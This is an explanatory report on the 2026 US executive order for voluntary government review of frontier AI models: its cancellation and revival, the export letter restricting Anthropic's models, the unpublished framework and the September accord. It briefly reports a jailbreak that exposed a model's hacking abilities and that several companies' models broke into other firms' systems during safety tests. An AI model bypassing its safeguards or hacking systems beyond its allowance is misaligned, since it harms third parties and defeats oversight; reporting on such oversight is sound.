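Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University and a former adviser to a Democratic-led Senate committee, blamed the factions for the "whiplash" of an order that was coming, then not coming, then due that afternoon, then cancelled. She was less sure than Frazier and Rozenshtein that the order was worth having. She told the Associated Press that testing the most capable models before release was a "reasonable idea", but that slow government scrutiny could greatly hinder innovation.

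Trump's own statements had also shifted. On May 15, after his summit with Xi Jinping, he said the United States and China had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. Six days later, he cited the US lead over China as his reason for not signing the order for a voluntary review at home. The two positions can be reconciled, since a rule that binds both countries would not make either fall behind, but he did not offer that explanation.

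A president has every right to refuse an order he dislikes, and to take advice from someone outside the government before deciding. The staff also share the blame, since they planned a ceremony before settling the text. But the critics' main point still holds, because Sacks made his objections when the drafters had no chance to answer them.

Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that stability would have to come from Congress. Even if Trump had signed the order on May 21, he could have revoked it after another call. A statute would be much harder to undo, but the Republican divisions that made the order fragile also made a statute hard to pass.

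## How the order was revived and signed on June 2

Trump signed the order on June 2, one week after Frazier and Rozenshtein criticised its cancellation. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, a notice on the legal site Lawfare, called the signed text "nearly identical" to the draft leaked on May 22. Trump had told Politico on the day of the leak that he had "many" concerns about the order. Officials made two substantive changes to the draft.

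### From the cancellation to Trump's approval

Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross rewrote very little of the order, even though a senior official told WIRED shortly before the signing that the administration was "back to the drawing board". They must have spent most of their effort persuading Trump.

The companies helped them. Bessent had been meeting AI executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, to look for a way forward. According to WIRED, leaders of several big developers warned officials that models would keep getting stronger, so the White House could not postpone an order indefinitely. Senior aides made much the same case to Trump. WIRED does not name the firms, though OpenAI and Anthropic had both reportedly supported a voluntary review in May. The developers' message probably mattered because David Sacks had told Trump that the order would hurt the industry, yet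 some of the industry's biggest companies were asking for one.

Aides told some companies that they expected Trump to sign eventually but did not know when. Trump discussed the order with Sacks and the White House staff on Monday, June 1, and approved it that night. WIRED's sources say he felt there was enough support in the industry for a 30-day window. Axios reported that aides drafted the final wording on Tuesday morning, while some people in the industry still believed negotiations were going on. Lawfare posted a notice of the signing at 12:48 that afternoon.

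Comparing the two texts helps test this account of why Trump changed his mind. Even if he had many objections in May, the revision openly addressed only one, the length of the window. Perhaps the length had bothered him most, or his staff answered the other objections with verbal assurances. He may also have cared less about the details than about whether the companies would complain. WIRED's explanation points to this last possibility, but its sources regarded the signing as a success for Wiles and had reason to describe a president won over by good arguments.

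Trump signed the order in private, without the usual livestream, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The article suggests this may have been deliberate, since it let the White House have an AI policy without a public confrontation with the industry. The timetable is a simpler explanation, because short notice had kept several chief executives away from the May ceremony and an approval on Monday night left even less time to invite them.

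### What changed in the text

The most widely noticed change was in Section 3. Developers can now give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, down from up to 90 days in the May draft. CSIS thinks the number was a compromise between officials worried about security and those who sympathised with the industry. Some companies had wanted 14 days, but O'Brien reported that 30 was shorter than some in the industry had expected.

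BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's note on the signed text, identifies the other change. The May draft required the officials who designed the tests and the framework to consult the director of NIST, while the signed order requires them to consult the secretary of commerce "through" that director. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so the same people will probably do the work, but Secretary Howard Lutnick now has a formal role in the process.

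The change could have been a consolation for Commerce, which had lost most of its argument with the intelligence agencies. It could also have been routine editing, since the same sentence names the NSA and CISA through their department heads and Cairncross through Wiles, and NIST's director was the only agency head within a department to appear there alone. Either way, Commerce gained little. The NSA director still decides on the threshold, and neither Lutnick nor NIST is among those the director must consult about it. Neither text mentions CAISI.

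The remaining edits were cosmetic. The drafters changed "U.S. Tech Force" to "United States Tech Force", spelled out the budget office's name in one place, and fixed a list that had two items numbered (ii). The clearinghouse, the classified tests, the choice of trusted partners and the instructions to prosecutors did not change. The deadlines run from the date of signing, so the framework was due on August 1 instead of July 20.

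Much of the first coverage overstated the retreat. O'Brien's Associated Press report said it was not immediately clear how far the order differed from the one Trump had refused to sign, which was reasonable within an hour or so of its release. Other outlets described differences that did not exist. WIRED wrote that the first version "would have required" companies to provide access 90 days ahead. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* listed the no-licensing clause among the signs that the White House had loosened the order. The Washington Times (2026) presented the clause similarly and described the hiring of cybersecurity specialists as new.

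| Reported change | Outlet | What the May draft had |
|---|---|---|
| Review became voluntary | The Next Web, WIRED | A "voluntary framework", as in the signed order |
| The order now rules out licensing | CyberScoop, The Washington Times | The same clause, word for word |
| Companies gained influence over which models count | CyberScoop | The same provision for developers to ask the government about a model |
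| New hiring of cybersecurity specialists | The Washington Times | The same instruction, with the same 60 days |
| The government lost formal authority to evaluate models | The Next Web | No such authority |
| Reporting duties for developers became softer | The Next Web | No such duties |

Some of these reports may reflect earlier drafts, since officials did consider compulsory review in early May. But Trump did not reject a compulsory review on May 21. The leaked text had been public for eleven days when he signed the order, so anyone could have compared them.

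### When Sacks won his concessions

Sources in Axios credited Sacks with the voluntary design, the no-licensing clause and the 30-day window. Only the window changed after the cancellation.

The voluntary design came earlier. On May 5, Politico reported a plan for compulsory approval, but by May 20 Axios's account of the White House readout described a voluntary scheme. If Sacks secured that change, he did so in those two weeks, while he was still working with the drafters.

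The clause is harder to date. It was in the text Politico published on the morning of May 22, so the drafters had accepted it by then. Officials were still arguing about the order late on May 20, the night Sacks raised the fear that a voluntary review would become mandatory, and they could have added the clause in response. They could equally have written it weeks earlier. Either way, when Sacks phoned Trump, the drafters had already added the clause he wanted or were about to.

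His call gained him 60 days, at least on paper. He may also have gained an informal limit on the order's scope. On the day of the signing, the White House posted on social media that "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and said that doing so would be overreach with "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Sacks replied that this matched the discussions behind his claim that the order covers only a "step-change" in hacking ability, a limit that appears in neither text.

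This understanding may have been the more valuable concession if officials reached it after May 21, but Sacks did not say when the discussions took place. The NSA director could ignore the understanding without violating the order.

### Who won

WIRED called the signing a victory for Wiles. Politico, as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called it "the AI industry's latest victory" in avoiding heavier oversight. CSIS wrote in the title of its analysis that accelerationists "still rule the roost".

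The argument that Wiles won is that the signed order kept the review of models, which officials had considered dropping in late May. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks "won the battle of delaying the executive order, but he lost the war". Cooksey pointed out that the government still sets the standard for a covered model and helps choose the trusted partners, and that the fear of a voluntary system becoming mandatory was as justified as before.

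Sacks had told the drafters in May that he could live with the order but wanted a shorter window, and he got almost exactly that, so "lost the war" is too strong. But he did not win the argument that officials say he made to Trump by phone, that a federal review before release was a mistake in itself.

CSIS also makes a good argument, but its best evidence comes from before May 21. In early May Kevin Hassett was comparing AI models to drugs awaiting approval, and two weeks later only a voluntary scheme remained. CSIS acknowledges that the cancelled draft was already voluntary. During those weeks, opponents of regulation won the larger dispute over whether the government could compel anyone, and Wiles won the smaller dispute that followed.

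CSIS also took the delay as a sign that technology executives hold "astonishing sway" over the government, though executives pressed for the order to go ahead too. But companies' complaints had helped delay the order in May, and if WIRED is right that Trump approved it once he thought the industry would accept 30 days, their consent decided the matter in June.

Other coverage treated the order as a first step towards regulation. WIRED called it the first major directive on AI regulation of Trump's second term, but noted that it imposes no formal regulation. *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (Bond and Shivaram, 2026) described it as a shift away from the administration's hands-off approach and added that any actual rules would have to come from Congress. The Next Web thought that a later government could strengthen the structures the order created.

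The White House rejected this reading. The fact sheet it issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasts Trump's approach with Biden's "top-down" rules and repeats a phrase Wiles had used against Hassett in May, that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". It does not mention the 30 days or the NSA. It describes the classified tests as something "against which industry may assess their models", which sounds like a service for developers. But under the order, the government assesses the models, and an intelligence chief decides how capable they must be to qualify.

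As the White House said, the order did not regulate anybody. But for the first time, it made an official responsible for deciding which models were dangerous enough for special treatment, and it set a deadline for the test. Supporters and opponents of regulation could both see why this mattered.

### The companies and the critics

Anthropic called the order "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI" and said it looked forward to helping the White House carry it out. OpenAI and Google also called it an important step. All three already had testing agreements with CAISI, so they were praising something close to their existing practice. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said safety frameworks should continue to develop "through democratic institutions", with input from technical experts and a broad range of other people. That sounds like a request for legislation,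 though Lehane did not say which legislature should act.

Several people who otherwise disagree about regulation approved of the voluntary design but worried about how officials would use it. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute thought the order imperfect but "a step in the right direction". He objected to how much discretion it gave the NSA director, calling this a "dangerous precedent" because the government could "weaponize" the process against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, was glad the order tried to avoid a mandatory licence, but warned that officials must not use it to punish companies for political or arbitrary reasons.

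Senator Mark Warner, who complained to Bessent the next day that the order was watered down, liked the NSA's role. He said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year". He also promised to watch for officials using the partnerships to make companies change their products or terms of service for partisan ends.

These worries were well founded in June 2026. Three months earlier, the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had blacklisted Anthropic over a contract term. The order requires "appropriate" protections for what developers hand over, but those protect the company's secrets and would not help a company that thought the NSA had put its model over the threshold out of spite.

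CSIS raised a related concern, arguing that Wiles's role in the provision on covered models put political judgement ahead of technical skill. The order gives her a smaller role than this criticism implies. The officials who design the tests consult her "through the National Cyber Director", Cairncross, and she is not among the people the NSA director consults on the threshold. But Cairncross had no technical background in cybersecurity either, so the concern about technical skill still applies.

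Other Democrats said the order did too little. Representative Ted Lieu of California told reporters that the country needed a federal law and that the states would have to act until Congress did, according to Semafor. The day after the signing, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, wrote to Bessent to ask what the Treasury had done to protect the financial system from attacks that use AI, the same danger that had led him to summon the bank chiefs in April.

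### Bessent's talks with China

Bessent had another reason to want the order signed. He was expected to lead negotiations with China on AI, and a person familiar with the matter told WIRED that those talks were on hold until the administration settled its domestic policy. With the order in place, he could start exploring a similar international framework.

The idea came from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing in mid-May. According to the think tank Brookings, Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep "nonstate actors" such as criminals or terrorists from getting the most powerful models. China's foreign ministry confirmed on May 19 that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between the governments. Trump cancelled the signing two days later.

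That made it hard for Bessent to ask China to have its developers show new models to the authorities, or release them first to a few trusted organisations, when Trump had just refused to endorse a voluntary version of the same thing. Chinese officials could also have asked which agency would carry out any American promise, and that was not settled until June 2.

The order removed this obstacle, but in late July officials were still planning the talks for September and had not fixed the dates, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They were to be the first American dialogue with China on AI under the Trump administration. On September 20 Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York and said afterwards that the talks had been successful and had focused on trade and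 AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

Xi came to Washington a few days later. He and Trump agreed to set up an AI safety channel to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, the same reason he had given for cancelling the order in May.

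Bessent came closest to the order's approach in a November 10 speech, which Reuters covered in a story reprinted as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That would let each government learn how the other tests without giving it access to the other's models, and it is much less than a shared framework.

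Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on the sidelines of a regional summit on November 18 and 19. Trump spoke there against global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). After returning, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The military agreement does not address Bessent's original aim of keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists.

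## What happened once the order was in force

On Friday, June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used separate export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. His letter to the company required an export licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Fable was a version of the same model for wider commercial release, according to Fortune (2026). In response, Anthropic switched off both models worldwide, including for Americans.

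### How an export rule shut down a model at home

American export law covers goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office in the Commerce Department, decides which of them need a licence under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Access to Anthropic's models had not needed one. Lutnick's letter changed that, and led to a shutdown inside the United States, in four steps:

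1. Commerce usually publishes its export rules, and they apply to everyone. An "is informed" letter goes privately to one company and tells it that certain transactions now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce sends these letters fairly regularly, for example to stop makers of chips and chip-making equipment from supplying particular Chinese buyers.
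2. An export doesn't have to leave the country. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". An Indian engineer who reads a controlled blueprint in Texas has received an export to India. Anthropic's own foreign employees therefore needed a licence too.
3. Customers never receive a copy of Fable. They send text to Anthropic's computers and get text back. Lutnick's letter treated this remote use as a release of the technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis.
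4. Anthropic said it had no technical means of blocking only foreigners at short notice. The only way to obey the letter was to block everybody.

The claim that remote use counts as an export is the weakest part of the legal argument. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

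Treating a model as controlled technology was also new. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name that item. Even the Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered only model weights. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule because it "would have stifled American innovation".

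Lutnick cited as legal grounds the department's power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep exports away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis to the worry about foreign spies, but found no precedent for using the regulation against every foreigner in every country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive thrown out, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers.

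### The reported reasons

The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. The reported cause was a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers had found one for Fable that could let ordinary users access the full hacking abilities of Mythos, and an American company then told senior officials about it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, had raised concerns about the models with the White House.

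At a House hearing that S&P Global (2026) covered in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, would neither confirm nor deny the report about Jassy. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessing models was a job for another part of the department, CAISI. Trump's order does not mention CAISI, but its work apparently still mattered in Commerce's decision to act.

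Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. Even if that is true, the same weakness is more dangerous in a model that is better at hacking, because bypassing its safeguards gives users access to more harmful abilities. But if another developer's model had both the weakness and similar abilities, Commerce had no obvious reason to restrict only Anthropic's.

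Some observers suspected that Commerce had singled out the company because of its earlier fight with the Pentagon. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)).

Officials also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which is evidence against the strongest version of this suspicion. But OpenAI had shown its models to the government before the launch and then received a request, whereas Anthropic received a legal order after its launch. The difference could reflect hostility to Anthropic or simply the timing.

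Anthropic said on June 12 that the government should "have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a process set out in statute. But it complained that Lutnick's action was neither transparent nor "grounded in technical facts".

### The release in stages

House members Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether it had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily. They also asked what would have to happen before Commerce lifted the restriction, and who would decide.

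On June 26 Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt anyone from the requirement for Fable 5.

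This was very similar to the process set out in Trump's order. The government dealt with the model first, then trusted partners got it, and other customers had to wait. But officials arranged this sequence through exemptions from a legal ban, five weeks before the voluntary framework was due.

On June 30, after about two and a half weeks of negotiations, Commerce withdrew more of the restriction, which S&P Global calls a partial reversal. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. The episode gave other developers little guidance, because Commerce had published no standard that a model's safeguards had to meet.

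Kessler confirmed in July that the original letter had not gone through a review by other departments. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but he said BIS doesn't need their formal approval to send an "is informed" letter. This did not fully answer the House members, who had asked about a separate process of consultation and public notice. They said the law requires that process before Commerce identifies an emerging technology, one of the two grounds for Lutnick's letter.

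Members of both parties were uneasy about this way of making policy. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the committee, said that private letters to individual companies were increasingly replacing transparent rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

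Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could make the controls more predictable by identifying the technical features that concern it and publishing a rule in a category it keeps for newly controlled items. Developers would then know in advance what would make a model subject to the controls. Foreign developers would also learn from the rule where American officials see the danger, but this seems a small drawback compared with leaving every American company to guess.

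### The no-licensing clause and the predictions from May

For about two weeks Anthropic could not offer Mythos 5 without a licence, despite the order's no-licensing clause. Lutnick did not breach the clause, because he relied on the 2018 export law and a regulation under it rather than the order. If a court found that export law does not cover remote use of a model, his letter would be unlawful for that reason, not because of the clause.

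People who opposed the order in May had predicted that a voluntary review would turn into de facto licensing. The government did block an Anthropic model in June, but this gives their prediction limited support, because Lutnick could have sent the same letter if Trump had never signed the order.

Kessler's testimony in July gives the opponents a much better argument. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, doubted that the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model, and that any company thinking of skipping the voluntary review now knew it. His office had just taken two models off the market, and he was telling developers that it could do so again to companies that stayed out of the review.

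That comes close to de facto licensing. It was one official's answer under questioning, and BIS would still need a legal ground for every new letter. But a developer with a model ready to launch would be unwise to rely on winning that argument in court, because it could lose sales in the meantime, as Anthropic did for more than two weeks. Thierer concluded in June that the vetting of models was "not voluntary at all". That was premature, because no framework existed yet, but Kessler's answer supports his conclusion.

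Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, had predicted that officials without a settled process would get what they wanted through private conversations, and that a process invented in a hurry would go too far. Lutnick's letter fits both predictions well. It was private, lacked approval from other departments, and cut off Americans because of a worry about foreigners. Supporters had hoped an order would replace this kind of improvisation. It had not yet done so in June, though the framework was still being written.

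The jailbreak is also a reasonable argument for the 30-day window. If government testers had found it a month before the launch, Anthropic could have fixed the safeguards before any customer depended on the model. But it is far from certain that they would have found it, since Anthropic had tested the model itself and had an agreement with CAISI.

### A framework that only some companies could read

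The White House finished the voluntary framework by August 1, as the order required, and decided not to publish it. A White House official told Axios on August 3 that it was complete (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official would not describe the contents or name the companies that had seen them. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports the same confirmation and gives no more detail.

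The order classifies the tests of hacking ability but not the framework, so many people had expected to read the framework. The official told Axios that the White House was not going to "broadcast" a document to everyone merely because it was unclassified. That explanation doesn't identify any harm from publication.

On August 4 officials went through the framework with companies at the White House. The guests included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), and Forlini adds Microsoft. Accounts differ on how many companies attended and on the status of the text. Forlini heard that various smaller companies attended and that the text was still a draft. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of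 companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Nolan reports that those present agreed to it.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and wrote that the country cannot have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, thought the subject belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", and was co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would put it there.

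### What is known of its terms

According to Nolan's sources and earlier press reports, the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

If the outline is accurate, the framework differs from the order in two ways. It covers "national security risks", which could include help with biological or chemical weapons, while the order's test concerns only hacking. It also appears to leave out open-weight models, which the order does not exempt.

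One practical reason for the exemption is that the strongest open-weight models mostly come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to volunteer for an American security review. Some observers also thought the exemption would help smaller companies catch up, because they would have fewer obligations. But officials in Washington worry most about the Chinese open-weight models, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A review before release is also more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, since a developer can switch off a closed model later, as Anthropic did in June, but cannot recall an open one that thousands of people have downloaded. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that narrow criteria could leave gaps in what the government sees, and exempting open-weight models leaves a large one.

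Developers may hand over a covered model for up to 30 days before release. Officials reportedly asked for versions as close to launch as possible. These are better for testing safeguards because a weakness such as the Fable jailbreak lies partly in protections that a company adds late, so testers can't find it in an unfinished version.

Late submission also makes delay more likely, because the review can't run alongside a company's earlier preparations. If a model is nearly ready only two weeks before its planned release, a full 30-day review delays the release by 16 days. The shorter window therefore prevents delays, as David Sacks hoped it would, only if the government takes much less than the 30 days it is allowed.

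A group of officials from several parts of the administration would run the reviews, with no single agency in charge. That may ease the fear that the NSA alone could punish a company it disliked, but it also makes it harder to know whom to hold responsible for a slow or unfair review.

During a review, the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs access in detail. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", which may refer to government employees. That reading fits the order better, because the order requires safeguards against insiders who steal or leak what developers hand over, and limiting officials' access would be an obvious way to provide them. Nolan instead takes the sentence to mean that a company's own staff would have limited use of their model while the government examined it. If Nolan is right, the restriction would be a serious burden,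 because developers use unreleased models for their own research and programming. It would also greatly weaken the argument that a review delays only the release, not development.

### The complaints of smaller developers

Smaller and open-source labs complained mainly that they had not seen the rules and that they feared customers would come to prefer closed models the government had reviewed. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model at all. An exemption from the review would put them at a disadvantage, since a bank choosing between two models might take the one that federal officials had examined.

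The complaint about secrecy is the stronger of the two, because a large developer that was at the White House on August 4 can plan its next release around the framework, while a start-up that hopes to build a comparable model in a year can't and may not know which official to ask. The worry about customers depends on whether they learn which models the government has reviewed, and they may not, since the framework and the results are both unpublished.

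On September 9 a coalition of 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The signatories rarely agree about regulation. They included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which wants stricter federal rules, as well as the Center for American Progress, the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute.

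ARI and the other signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security, but they wanted the standards, requirements, structure and operational details released. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and let them shape the rules in their favor. They also pointed out that Congress was trying to write its own frontier-model law and could not learn from the framework without seeing it.

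They asked the administration only to publish who qualifies, whom to contact and how long each step takes, none of which would show anyone how to beat a hacking test. Publishing this would also have helped the administration answer Thierer, who was by then accusing it of building "a behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden.

### The clearinghouse and the models reviewed so far

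GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, was due on July 2 and started twelve days late, on July 14. In a July 9 report, the Congressional Research Service noted that the order provides no new money and that the Treasury had not requested any specifically for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Without a dedicated budget, the clearinghouse may be able to pass on reports of flaws and agree on priorities, but it will struggle to pay for checking reports and helping volunteers write patches. That work is slow and, judging by the figures from the spring, is the main bottleneck.

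The Congressional Research Service also warned that federal systems holding threat data, details of developers' models and the list of unpatched flaws would become a target for attackers.

The government examined several models over the summer. It worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched publicly on July 9. On July 21, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The government had also assessed Anthropic's two models in June, though officials intervened only after the models launched.

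All of this happened before the framework was finished. The largest developers were therefore willing to show their models to the government without it, as the order's opponents had argued in May. But the action against Anthropic may have put pressure on them to do so. OpenAI described its restricted launch as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". It evidently wanted the framework to replace one-off requests.

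The government's reviews since August are much harder to follow. The framework and the threshold are both unpublished, so the public learns of a review only when a company or an official chooses to mention it. For example, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on September 28 over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke the next day about the company's own safety standards. It is unclear from that account whether a government review contributed to the halt.

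On June 5, three days after signing the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which tells the national security agencies to work with industry so that their staff can use the most advanced models widely. It also directs the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to help companies protect their models and data centres, for instance through joint testing. The NSA therefore has a role in judging which models are dangerous, securing them and acquiring them for its own work. Combining these roles could make its testing better informed, but developers may find it hard to refuse a review by an agency that is also a customer.

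### The self-regulatory body that stalled

In August the administration considered a more ambitious executive order. Officials had circulated a draft calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, which cites two people who had viewed a draft.

In a self-regulatory organisation, an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members, usually under a government agency's supervision. The best-known American example is FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers and can examine, fine and expel firms. For AI, such a body could employ specialists at industry salaries and update its tests faster than a federal agency. But the largest members might write rules that suit themselves and burden newcomers. The smaller labs had the same fear about the framework.

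FINRA works because federal law requires most brokers to join. Trump could not impose that requirement on AI companies by executive order, so membership would have been voluntary unless Congress acted. A company that disliked a ruling could have left, although, judging by Kessler's remarks, it might have had a reason to stay.

Discussions continued after the draft stalled. By mid-September, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). They had a new reason for concern because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed over the summer that their models had broken into other companies' systems during safety tests. OpenAI's case involved an unreleased model, and a review of nearly finished models shortly before launch comes too late to prevent such incidents.

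### The order and the accord of September 29

On September 29 Trump issued two documents about AI. One was an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). The other was an accord that he signed with six technology executives and posted on his Truth Social account. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) correctly treats them as separate, but some reports conflated them.

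The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Letters, reports, websites and policy documents must use the new term, but existing rules, contracts and grants may keep the old one. The new term means whatever the law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). The order gave Michael Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to draft a proper definition for Congress. It does not affect which models the government reviews.

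The accord has more substance. It fits on one page and asks companies to set up four layers of control, which The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* lists:

- monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, with attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
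- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports.

Companies are to make sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a clear reference to the summer's incidents. The signatories besides Trump were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI was by then part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also counts six firms. Microsoft had been at the August meeting but did not sign.

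Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it has no legal penalties. He said he might appoint a board of about ten people to watch over the industry and would name someone to oversee the accord. Its text includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

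The accord neither extends nor replaces the June framework. Its four layers do not include a government review, and nothing in the reported terms of either September document amends the June order. The two arrangements exist side by side and check different things:

| | June order and its framework | September accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Government officials | The company's staff and an external auditor |
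| What they check | A model close to launch, for up to 30 days | The company's controls, during training and use |
| Dangers covered | Hacking in the order, wider national security risks in accounts of the framework | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that act in unintended ways |
| Who receives the findings | The government | A committee of the company's board |
| Is the text public? | The order is, but the framework isn't | Yes |

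The accord fills one gap in the framework because its controls also apply during training, long before a model's launch. It resembles Dean Ball's proposal for independent auditors, but Ball wanted the government to certify them, while the accord has each company choose its auditor. An auditor paid by the company it reviews has some reason to be lenient, and its findings go to that company's board.

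Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, but his colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. The external audits and board committees could still make a difference if the companies appoint people willing to report bad news.

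The administration signalled that day that it did not favour stricter review. Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei, standing with Trump outside the White House, was more guarded, saying that the technology's risks were very real and that the mechanism for dealing with them was "still under discussion".

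### The position in December 2026

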